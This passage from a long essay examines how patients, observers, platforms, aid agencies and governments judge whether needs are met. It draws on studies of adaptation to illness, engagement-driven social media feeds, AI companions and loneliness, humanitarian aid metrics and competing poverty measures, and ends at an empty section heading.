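The best evidence that people really change comes from patients with a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that divert the bowel so that it empties into a bag. Whether surgeons can later reverse the operation depends mostly on anatomy. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients for six months after surgery. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those with a permanent bag and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those who could hope for a reversal. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, so their expectations may explain the difference. These figures are rough because only 33 patients gave comparable answers at the beginning and the end.

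Outsiders are not easy to correct because they seem too gloomy about some illnesses but not gloomy enough about pain. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (2005), Damschroder and colleagues found that people with pain rated it as worse than people without it did. They had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. An observer may underestimate the effect of a headache while overestimating the effect of something visible, such as a wheelchair.

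Having had a condition does not guarantee good judgement about it either. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed. The researchers asked how much of their lifespan people would give up for better health. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as members of the public did. The researchers suggest that former patients relied on a theory about how the colostomy had affected them instead of remembering it accurately. But *Happily Hopeless* found that people whose colostomies were reversible did not become more satisfied over time, so some former patients may correctly remember a worse experience than current patients are having.

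Whether adaptation makes a rating less trustworthy depends on what has changed. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles debating whether patients or the public should judge how bad a health condition is, and found several kinds of adaptation described in them. A cyclist who can no longer use her legs may take up wheelchair sport, and people often become more skilful with the abilities they still have. In these cases the person's life has improved, and when she says so she is reporting a fact that outsiders missed. Other people control their happiness by hoping only for what they can achieve. That is closer to Sen's worry, though it need not be irrational when the condition is permanent.

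Health agencies disagree about whose valuations of illness to use. When Helgesson and colleagues wrote, England's NICE, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, recommended using the public's valuations, while its Swedish counterpart preferred those of people with the condition. One common argument for asking the public is that taxpayers pay for treatment. Paying is a reason to give the public a say in the decision, but it doesn't make healthy people better judges of what an illness is like.

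People may also be answering a different question from the one the observer has in mind. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes, found that they answered questions about quality of life by describing the good things they still experienced, without subtracting the bad or comparing their lives with their earlier ones. Someone who says "my life is good" in this sense is not denying that she has lost a great deal.

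A good life also doesn't show that a person has no unmet needs. A cheerful dialysis patient would still die without dialysis. In the French follow-up study, people who relied on a yes-or-no code to communicate reported a lower quality of life than others did. The study can't show that the code was the cause, but a person who can only answer yes or no cannot easily mention a need that nobody has asked about. An official who refused to buy locked-in people better communication devices because they rate their lives highly would be making the same mistake as the official who decided that disabled students didn't need universities.

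The patients were not right about everything. Those on dialysis thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people's average was only 0.83. The patients seem to have known how they felt but overestimated how much their illness affected their mood. Nisbett and Wilson found the same kind of mistake about causes in healthy people.

Some researchers would use such findings to delay a person's decision. Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They propose that doctors accept a request to die only once the patient's well-being has had time to settle, which may take up to a year. The case for waiting is that a newly paralysed person is poorly placed to predict how the coming years will feel, and death is irreversible. But Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy patients may simply have died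 sooner, which would make long-term survivors look happier even if nobody had adapted. They also accept that people with locked-in syndrome are competent to make such decisions. More than a quarter of their respondents were unhappy after at least a year, so some patients made to wait would have been right about their future. Telling patients the odds helps them decide, but making them wait overrules them, at least for a time, and therefore needs a justification beyond the researchers' better knowledge of the averages.

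### Who gets believed

In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker described cases where people get less credibility than they deserve, or lack the words to make themselves understood, because of their social position. She called these epistemic injustices, meaning wrongs done to people as knowers.

*Testimonial injustice* occurs when a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair is in hospital with pneumonia and tells the doctor that she enjoys her life and wants every treatment available. He assumes that nobody in her position could mean it, and suggests keeping her comfortable instead. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* warns that biases against disability can cause this kind of conflict when someone else judges a patient's quality of life. It would be different if the doctor doubted her because she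 had told a nurse the opposite that morning. He might be mistaken, but he would be responding to evidence about her rather than to a prejudice about disabled people. Barnes worries that the idea of adaptive preferences makes such prejudice seem respectable, since the doctor could say that his patient had merely adapted.

*Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a society lacks the concepts that people need to make sense of an important part of their experience, because people like them have had little part in shaping those concepts. One of Fricker's examples is Wendy Sanford, an American woman who became depressed after her son was born in the 1960s. She and her husband both blamed her, and both were wrong. At a women's discussion group, she heard people talk about postnatal depression, and within an hour she understood that her depression was not a personal failing. An observer who had simply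 deferred to her account before that meeting would have left her without help. She lacked the concept of postnatal depression, and she got it from other women who had been through the same thing.

Fricker recognised that people can also have too much credibility, but thought that this did not usually wrong the person who was believed too readily. José Medina replied in 2011 that it can wrong somebody else, because listeners often weigh speakers against each other. For example, the manager of Paolo, the resident who says he has no problem with voices, may think well of him but automatically accept whatever the nurse says, so Paolo loses every disagreement with her.

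Patients can receive too much credibility as well. A doctor who is anxious not to dismiss a patient might prescribe the antibiotics she asks for when she has a virus. She is right about how ill she feels but wrong that antibiotics would help. Accepting every report of contentment at face value also harms people because, as Begon notes, those who don't recognise their own mistreatment may never get redress. A listener can avoid both errors by believing people more about some things than others. For example, he can fully accept what a dialysis patient says about her mood this week and still doubt her estimate of how happy she would have been with healthy kidneys.

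## How do organisations judge whether they are meeting people's needs?

The managers of a large organisation rarely meet the people whose needs they judge, whereas a doctor who doubts a patient's account can talk to her. Managers therefore rely mostly on data the organisation already collects, usually on how much it has delivered and how much people have used what it provides.

### From use to a need met

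The company that runs Ruth's messaging app automatically records when she opens it and how many messages she sends. To find out whether she is lonely, it would have to ask her, and she might not answer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that online platforms have little or no data on how much people benefit from using them. Surveys could provide some, but far less than platforms collect on engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other kinds of use.

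Aid agencies also have to pay extra to measure need. When funding fell in 2025, the UN's migration agency cancelled the contracts of more than 100 interviewers in Sudan. This undermined a needs assessment there until emergency money arrived, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to Data Availability on HDX in 2025* (2026).

Suppose the app's records show only that Ruth opened it on 28 evenings last month. A manager might infer that she wanted to use it, that she wanted it for company, that she got company from it, and that she got enough. Each inference sounds reasonable, but together they lead the manager to the same conclusion as Ruth's brother, with no more evidence than he has about whether she is lonely.

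The count also becomes less informative once the company tries to raise it. If the app starts sending Ruth an alert every evening, she will probably open it more often, whether or not she gets more companionship.

### A feed that people use more and value less

Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. To study this problem, the researchers built a mathematical model of a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side.

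Call the user Tom. He reads a feed one post at a time, and four numbers describe his visit:

- *v* is the average value of a post to his reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else he could do in the time it takes to read a post.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that his reflective side wants another. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.
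- *p* is the probability that a post hooks his impulsive side, which then moves on to the next post before his reflective side can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the feed.

The averages for a visit are then:

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both equations, the first part covers the posts Tom wants to read, and the second covers those he reads after he wants to stop. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. Tom wants two posts on average, and each is worth 2 more to him than his alternative, so the visit is worth 4. If p rises from 0 to 0.75, he reads three extra posts that each lower the visit's value by 1, leaving it worth 1.

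| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| At Tom's limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Past his limit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

A company that records only how many posts Tom reads cannot tell whether a visit of five posts was worth 1 or 10 to him. His reflective side decides whether to open the feed at all, so if the company keeps making the feed harder to stop reading, it will see him read more and more and then suddenly stop coming. His use peaks just before he stops, when his visits are worth nothing to him.

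Moreishness isn't always bad for the user. If the posts that hook Tom are also better, so that v rises to 4 as p rises to 0.5, his visit is worth 5 instead of 4. Engagement can be misleading even without moreishness. For example, a long series of instructional videos might keep someone watching for an hour when a short one would have taught them the same thing.

The company in this model makes the mistake even though it wants only to benefit its users. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on Tom's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only data on his behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to check what the larger record of behaviour means. A company could ask some users after a visit how satisfied they were and how long they had wanted to stay, and see whether longer visits go with more satisfaction. But it shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, because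 someone who never visits has no unwanted time.

The model assumes that Tom's reflective preferences are his real ones. His behaviour cannot confirm this, just as Nadia's could not confirm what observers assumed about her dessert. Even a visit that Tom values highly on reflection may not meet any need.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A model can show only that use and value could differ. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for an actual difference on Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets partly by predicting whether a user would reply, share or linger. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets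 from accounts the person followed.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The study did not change anyone's feed, so it compares two selections of tweets and does not measure the effects of using either over time. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

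| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform when they had the engagement feed. Users preferred this feed overall, but by a very small margin, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a poor measure of what these users said they wanted, and for political tweets it could have led a manager to the wrong conclusion.

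Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. So a platform that gave people what they asked for might show them less from people they disagree with. If voters need to hear from the other side, their stated preferences are an imperfect guide to that need too.

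The study has other limits. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating tweets one by one in a survey is also more reflective than scrolling, which may be why people's ratings differed from their behaviour. That explanation would fit the model of Tom, but the study did not test whether impulsive reading caused the difference.

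### Loneliness after talking to an AI companion

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. They are a better test than feeds because their makers say they reduce loneliness, and researchers can ask users whether that is true.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who chatted with an AI companion, and about as much (38.4 to 31.3) among those who chatted with a stranger. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

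A larger experiment helps to explain the effect. Its 1,381 participants talked for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots: a friendly companion, an unemotional assistant, or one that could only do tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but did not fall with the task-only chatbot. Participants also felt more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25) or the task-only chatbot (12). All three groups talked for the same length of time, so the companion's effect can't have come just from having something to do.

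It is less clear whether the relief lasts. In another of the experiments, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session but by only about one point a day over the week, so most of the relief had gone by the next session. A control group of 362 people who only answered the questions also became less lonely, by 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

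These experiments are good evidence that talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. Of the four claims about Ruth, they support the claim that people experience some company. They give little evidence that a companion provides enough company to prevent the harms of isolation. The comparison with strangers is a low standard, since a 15-minute chat with a stranger would not meet most people's need for company either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. But the peers had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

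### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial with 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

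On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because everybody in the trial used one. The season could have caused both changes, and in De Freitas and colleagues' study, the control group became less lonely without a chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for where they had started. This does not establish that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. Still, a company should not treat long conversations as evidence that it is relieving loneliness, since the people having them tended to be doing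 worse.

Random assignment does allow comparisons between types of chatbot, and the differences were small. Among people who talked for equally long, those using either voice were a little less lonely than those using text, and those assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people talked, so comparing people who talked equally long leaves out part of the effect of chatbot type.

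### Two weeks without AI

In a trial from November 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. This group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported, but general well-being did not differ significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, when 442 participants answered another survey. By then the two-week group reported using AI less than the others, so the later result may partly reflect a lasting change of habit.

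About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, although about 80% had used AI for social purposes at some time. Relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. If someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet, OpenAI's records will show the request and perhaps an excellent answer, but not that the person would otherwise have asked a colleague in person and stayed to talk.

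Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Only 41.5% of the written answers from the two-week group described better social interactions, while 42.3% described little or no change. But the researchers assigned the break at random, so the result is much better evidence that AI use affects loneliness than the finding about heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial. It also doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues, because a chat can make someone less lonely that evening while months of using AI leave them with fewer reasons to talk to other people.

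### When users say yes and observers doubt it

Suppose Victor talks to an AI companion every evening and says it meets his need for company. His sister doubts it because he hardly sees anyone.

Many users would side with Victor. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups by factors such as how close they felt to it and how useful they found it. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how well people said the AI met their need for closeness, but only 4% of the variation in how lonely they were. The 34% is less impressive than it looks, because people who feel close to an AI are likely to say that it gives them closeness. The 4% suggests that someone can have a satisfying relationship with an AI and still be about as lonely as other users. However, one finding fits poorly with Victor's sister's view: the small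 group with the closest bonds was the least lonely of the five.

Researchers have reasons not to rely on what users say in interviews and surveys. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) warns that people may misremember their experiences and that these methods can miss long-term effects. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which users said that AI companions gave them emotional validation and a chance to practise social skills. However, a separate analysis found more expressions of several psychological and social difficulties among companion users. That analysis did not randomly assign people to use a companion, so the users' lives may have been getting harder for other reasons.

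In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. This fits the sister's worry that the companion is replacing human contact. But the links were weak, and because engagement, contact and well-being were all measured in that second survey, they don't show which came first. Victor might have turned to the companion because his friends had already moved away.

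Victor is the better judge of whether he feels lonely after a conversation, and the short experiments make it plausible that the companion is why he doesn't. His sister's doubts are about things he can't observe directly, such as whether he would see more people without it, or whether isolation is harming him in ways he doesn't feel. Zhao and colleagues' trial gives her some support, but its participants mostly used AI for work. A trial that assigned people like Victor to a few weeks without their companions would be more relevant, if it also measured what they did instead. If he has as many visitors as before he got the companion, she has little evidence against him beyond averages for other people.

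### Counting people reached

Aid agencies have a stronger claim to be meeting needs than a feed or a chatbot does, because much of what they deliver is food, water and medicine. They also report results by counting deliveries. *Humanitarians in action*, from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, records that agencies reached nearly 98 million people in 2025, or 65% of those they had aimed to help. People count as reached if they received at least one form of life-saving or life-sustaining assistance, so a family that received blankets but no food could be included.

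Ground Truth Solutions, which surveys people in crises and campaigns for agencies to listen to them, asks a different question: "Does the aid you receive currently cover your most important needs?" (Ground Truth Solutions, 2019). In 2021, it interviewed 2,612 people in the Central African Republic, and only 17% said that aid allowed them to cover their most important needs. OECD's *Lives in Crises*, based on surveys in several countries, found that most people thought aid did not meet their most important needs.

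According to Ground Truth Solutions (2023), people in Ukraine thought that aid met their needs and exceeded their expectations, which had not happened in any other country where the organisation collected such figures. In the organisation's phone survey in Haiti, 67% of people were dissatisfied with the available services. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the Central African Republic, because it measures satisfaction rather than whether people's needs were covered.

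An agency's count and its recipients' answers can both be accurate. Suppose an agency aims to help 1,000 families and reaches 650, and 20% of those say the aid covers their most important needs. The agency can report that it reached 65% of its target, although only 130 families, or 13% of the target, say the aid covers those needs. A donor who saw only the 65% figure would think much better of the programme than one who saw the 13% figure.

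When aid organisations ask people whether their most important needs are being met, each person decides which needs those are. The answers show how much people still lack, which a count of deliveries leaves out. But a "no" does not prove that the aid failed, because an organisation that delivers only food can't cover someone's need for work or safety. People may also say no because they hope for more aid, or yes because they are afraid of losing what they have. Differences between countries don't depend only on the aid either, since people who expect little may be easier to satisfy.

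### Agencies' assessments and recipients' priorities

Agencies decide what to deliver by looking at past deliveries and by assessing needs, often through household surveys that cover several kinds of need, such as food, water and shelter. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that REACH, a major producer of these surveys, carried out 14 in 2025, two fewer than in 2024. Only about half of the 14 covered a whole country.

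Being interviewed for such a survey gives people little influence if the agency chooses both the questions and the level at which a shortage counts as a need. Ground Truth Solutions' *Listening is not enough* (2022) quotes a statement by the heads of major aid organisations that communities' experience is "the most relevant measure of our performance". In the same report, a woman in Haiti says that "the only right we have is to receive".

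Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries over two years, and concludes that aid is not supporting people's greatest needs or aspirations. Sophie Tolstrup, Ground Truth Solutions' head of policy, says in *Less of the Same*, a Trumanitarian podcast about the organisation's 2025 findings, that people in Chad described food and water as problems they could take care of themselves. They wanted outsiders to invest in infrastructure, farming and adapting to the changing climate. Many people in Somalia feared that within five years fishing and farming would no longer support them.

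Agencies were moving in the opposite direction. As their funding collapsed in 2025, they drew up a shorter list of 86 million people to help first, and OCHA says they reached nearly 68 million of them. Someone who puts survival first will send food to a famine before building irrigation in Chad. The people in Chad may accept this and still say their most important need is a reliable income. They are applying a higher standard than survival and looking further ahead. Similarly, Ruth and her brother could agree about her life but disagree about whether her need for company was met.

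A community representative in the Central African Republic, whose account opens the podcast, says that the village asked an aid organisation to repair its schoolrooms, but the organisation built latrines instead. Although the villagers were so angry that they chased the organisation away, it could still have reported the latrines as delivered.

Agencies have also begun to record complaints. In Sudan, a shared system received 154,000 pieces of feedback in 2025, and agencies closed 89% of the cases. Collecting feedback is better than not asking, but the closure rate is another count of work done, because a closed case could mean that an agency solved the problem or only that somebody replied.

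### Risks that recipients cannot see

The villagers may still have needed latrines. Water that carries cholera can look and taste clean, and healthy people have no symptoms to suggest that they need protection. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, agencies helped 400,000 people ahead of cholera outbreaks they had predicted. A survey of felt needs could easily have missed the need for this help, because the harm had not happened yet.

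Asking people afterwards may not help either. If a vaccine works, a child doesn't get measles, and her parents can't tell whether she would have caught it without the vaccine. Health workers can tell whether the vaccine works by comparing cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Disease also spreads, so a family that declines a latrine or a vaccine puts its neighbours at risk as well as itself. For both reasons, an agency with good evidence of a risk can be right that people have a need even if none of them mentions it.

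This argument covers only the risks for which the agency has such evidence. Tests of the village's wells or records of recent illness could show that the village needed latrines, but not that it didn't need schoolrooms. The agency also had to learn some things from the villagers, such as whether people would use the latrines and what the children were doing without a school.

Even a delivery count can be good evidence when other research has established what the delivery does. In Gaza, health workers immunised nearly 600,000 children against polio in each of three rounds, or 94% to 100% of their target. Polio vaccine protects a child whether or not her parents value it, so this count is good evidence of how well the campaign met the need. But latrines protect people only if they are used, so an organisation that builds them would have to go back to check whether people use them and whether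 fewer people are getting diarrhoea.

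## Who decides what the members of a society need?

Governments make the same kind of judgement as the organisation that built latrines, but for a whole population. They decide what income is enough to live on, which services to pay for, and who counts as poor. Calling someone poor partly means saying that they have unmet needs, and researchers have three main ways of deciding who is poor.

### Three ways to count the poor

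Experts can decide by setting a poverty line. Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, consults widely on which goods and services represent a modest standard of living, then prices that basket. A Canadian household is officially poor if its income is below the cost of the basket.

Researchers can also ask people whether they have enough. In *Poor Britain*, Mack and Lansley (1985) quote a parent on benefits who felt poor because "my kids don't get what other kids get".

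Mack and Lansley's method lets the public decide what counts as a necessity. Mack explains in *Consensual method* that researchers first show people a list of items, such as a warm coat or a yearly visit to the dentist. An item counts as a necessity if more than half say that everyone should be able to afford it. A second survey then identifies who lacks these items because they can't afford them. Counting only people who can't afford an item answers an objection to an earlier index by the sociologist Peter Townsend, which treated going without a cooked breakfast as a sign of deprivation, although some people just don't want one.

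In Bradshaw's terms, the basket is a standard of normative need and people's own judgement is felt need. The third method uses a normative standard too, but the public helps to set it. The three methods can disagree about any particular person, as these invented people show:

| | Below the income line | Can't afford several necessities | Says income is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta earns a fair wage but has large debts. She can't afford a dentist, but says she gets by. | No | Yes | No |
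| Henry has a tiny pension, but he owns his home and has savings. | Yes | No | No |
| Lena earns well and lacks nothing on the list, but her mortgage leaves her stretched. | No | No | Yes |

Canada has recent figures for two of the methods. Statistics Canada's *Canada’s Official Poverty Dashboard of Indicators* (2026) gives a poverty rate of 11.0% for 2024, the latest year available. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, reports that 28% of people could not afford two or more of 11 necessities in spring 2026.

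To see whether the methods pick out the same people, researchers have to use all three in one survey. Notten, Seer and colleagues (2024) did this with 4,625 Canadian adults in 2023. They could not calculate the official line from their data, so they used another expert standard, half the median income before tax. They found that 17% of adults were poor by that standard, 25% were deprived by the public's list, and 27% said their income was not enough. The table compares the deprived group with each of the other two. The right-hand column is approximate because it combines several published percentages.

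| | Compared with low income | Compared with saying income is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Poor by both measures | 9% | 17% |
| Deprived only | 16% | 8% |
| Poor by the other measure only | 8% | 10% |
| Poor by neither | 67% | 65% |

Most deprived people did not have a low income, but many had costs that an income threshold does not account for. About 80% of them were worried about debt, compared with 48% of all adults, and 53% had a disability that limited their activities at least occasionally, compared with 36%. The group counted as deprived and the group who said their income was not enough were nearly equal in size, but about a third of each group was not in the other. Most people who lacked two or more items and still called their income enough had chosen the answer "just enough". Some may have grown used to going without, while others may care less about seeing a dentist than the list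 implies.

The gap can be much wider than in Canada. According to BTA's *Bulgaria Records EU's Second Highest Proportion of Subjectively Poor People*, 66.8% of people in Greece considered themselves poor in 2024. Destatis, Germany's statistical office, reports that only 19.6% of Greeks were below the income line, but 43.9% could not have met an unexpected expense. An income line set as a share of the median falls when the whole country gets poorer, so it may miss a good deal of hardship in Greece. Greeks may also be comparing their lives with how they lived before the debt crisis.

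None of the three measures is best for every purpose. When Canada introduced a public dental plan, the share of people who could not afford regular dental care fell from 22.8% in 2024 to 15.7% in 2026. An income line can't show this improvement, because the plan doesn't raise anyone's income. But researchers who use the public's list still need expert judgement to decide how many missing items count as deprivation. Notten and colleagues set the threshold at two, and setting it at three would have cut the deprivation rate from 25% to 17%. In *Deep material poverty* (2025), the UK government sets the threshold for children at four missing items out of 13.

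A majority vote also can't show what damages people's health. A vote is more relevant to Miller's standard of a minimally decent life, because a society's members help determine what counts as decent there.

Sometimes experts and the people concerned agree on a need, and it still goes unmet. Food Banks Canada's *2026 Poverty Report Cards* (2026) found that 66% of people receiving government support considered it inadequate. The official poverty line supports that judgement for social assistance, the benefit of last resort, which pays between 31% of that line in Nova Scotia and 64% in Prince Edward Island. These governments already have enough information about what recipients lack, but have decided to spend the money on something else.

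### False needs

The methods that rely on people's answers have a problem if society has shaped those answers. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that it has. He called a need false if powerful interests impose it on people and it perpetuates "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". His examples included most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying such a need may be very pleasant. But a man who works overtime to buy a new car every three years helps maintain an economy that leaves him no free time, and he doesn't ask whether he would rather have the time than the car.

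Marcuse's consumer learns to want whatever the factories can make. This is close to the reverse of an adaptive preference, in which a person stops wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable with the grapes it can't reach.

A need is not false just because it comes from outside the person. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in 1961 against a similar argument by John Kenneth Galbraith. People learn to want novels and symphonies because others produce them, but that doesn't make literature and music unimportant. Marcuse therefore has to rely on the other half of his definition, that satisfying the need does damage. This requires evidence of the damage and an account of who is entitled to judge it.

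Marcuse argued that individuals must decide which of their needs are false, but only once they are free to give their own answer. While advertisers and employers manipulate them, their answer isn't their own. He also said that no tribunal could justly decide for them. This leaves nobody who can decide at present, although Marcuse gave examples of false needs himself. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked in 1970 how Marcuse had acquired the right to tell other people what their true needs were, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everyone else.

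Marcuse could still be right about the overtime and the car, despite MacIntyre's question. An observer could test his claim that the workers' need is false by offering them shorter hours in a place with little advertising and seeing whether they still wanted the car. If they did, however, a follower of Marcuse could reply that they were not yet free enough. Unless somebody says in advance what conditions count as free, no answer from the workers could refute the claim.

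### Dictatorship over needs

Ferenc Fehér, Ágnes Heller and György Márkus were Hungarian philosophers who emigrated in the 1970s after living under a government that claimed to know what its citizens needed. In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), they analysed the Soviet Union and the states modelled on it, where officials decided what the economy would produce and justified their decisions by claiming to represent the real interests of society.

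Citizens had almost no way to correct the planners. Suppose planners order a million pairs of stiff brown boots. In a market, people could buy another brand, and the factory would learn from its unsold boots that people did not want them. In an economy with constant shortages, people buy the brown boots because there are no others, and the planners see that the boots have sold out. The customers also cannot vote for different planners, found a consumers' association or complain in a newspaper. Fehér, Heller and Márkus argued that the system worked to increase the resources that the ruling apparatus controlled, and did not even aim to satisfy needs.

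These states did provide many people with work, schooling and medical care. The criticism would hold even if the planners had been right about every need, because it concerns who had the power to decide and whether anyone could challenge them. Similarly, a doctor who correctly judged that Omar needed dialysis would still wrong him by forcing it on him.

Heller argued that a theorist who calls some needs true and others false is claiming to stand above society, and that a government which acts on this division ends up dictating to people. She concluded that everyone should recognise all felt needs as real, except those that people can satisfy only by using others as mere means, and that people should set priorities through public debate, since no society can satisfy all these needs at once.

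Heller's rule protects people from officials who dismiss what they say, but it does little for those who face a risk they can't see. Treating every expert claim as the start of a dictatorship would also mean rejecting the health workers who vaccinated children in Gaza. Unlike with these health workers, nobody could safely tell Soviet planners that they were wrong.

Markets alone don't solve the problem either. A shop learns what people want only if they have money to spend. Canadians who can't afford regular dental care barely appear in dentists' sales figures, however bad their teeth are.

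### A universal list, and how to fill it in

Doyal and Gough tried to keep the idea of objective needs without giving officials this kind of power. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), they use what they call intermediate needs to connect two universal needs, health and autonomy, to the varying satisfiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of intermediate needs includes clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, security in childhood and economic security. Each contributes to health or autonomy everywhere, and researchers can measure how well a country meets it.

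Doyal and Gough distinguish two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, people can choose what to do within their own culture. At the higher level, they can also question the culture and try to change it or leave it. The higher level offers a partial answer to Marcuse's puzzle about when people are free enough to judge their own needs, because an observer can check whether people have had an education, can read opposing views and can organise without fear.

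Doyal and Gough want decisions about how to meet a need to combine the codified knowledge of experts with what people have learned from living with the problem. Suppose a city wants to replace some damp houses with a tower block. Doctors can show that damp makes children's asthma worse, which parents might not have realised. The parents can point out that nobody on the tenth floor can keep an eye on a child playing outside. The city would make a better plan by using both facts than by using only one. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Doyal and Gough hope that open and well-informed debate will lead the two sides to agree.

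The philosopher Kate Soper admired Doyal and Gough's book, but pointed out in a review that any theory of universal human needs faces a dilemma. Hardly anyone will object to a theory limited to the claim that everyone needs health and autonomy, but a housing minister will learn nothing from it. Making the theory more precise makes it more useful, but also increases the risk of presenting one culture's idea of a good life as a fact about human beings. Doyal and Gough had compared statistics from many countries, found that Sweden performed best on average, and proposed its level of welfare as the long-term standard for judging other countries.

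The distinction between needs and satisfiers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The claim that everyone needs protective housing doesn't imply that everyone needs a Swedish flat. However, to measure "appropriate education", somebody still has to decide how many years of school are enough and what children should learn. Sweden's results are useful evidence against a government that calls high infant mortality unavoidable, because they show what a society can achieve, but they don't show that people everywhere would be harmed by having less than Swedes have.

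Soper still preferred the theory to cultural relativism, the view that needs exist only relative to a culture. Relativists mean to respect other people's ways of life, but anyone who would rather not help those people can use relativism as an excuse.

### How a claim changes on its way through an agency

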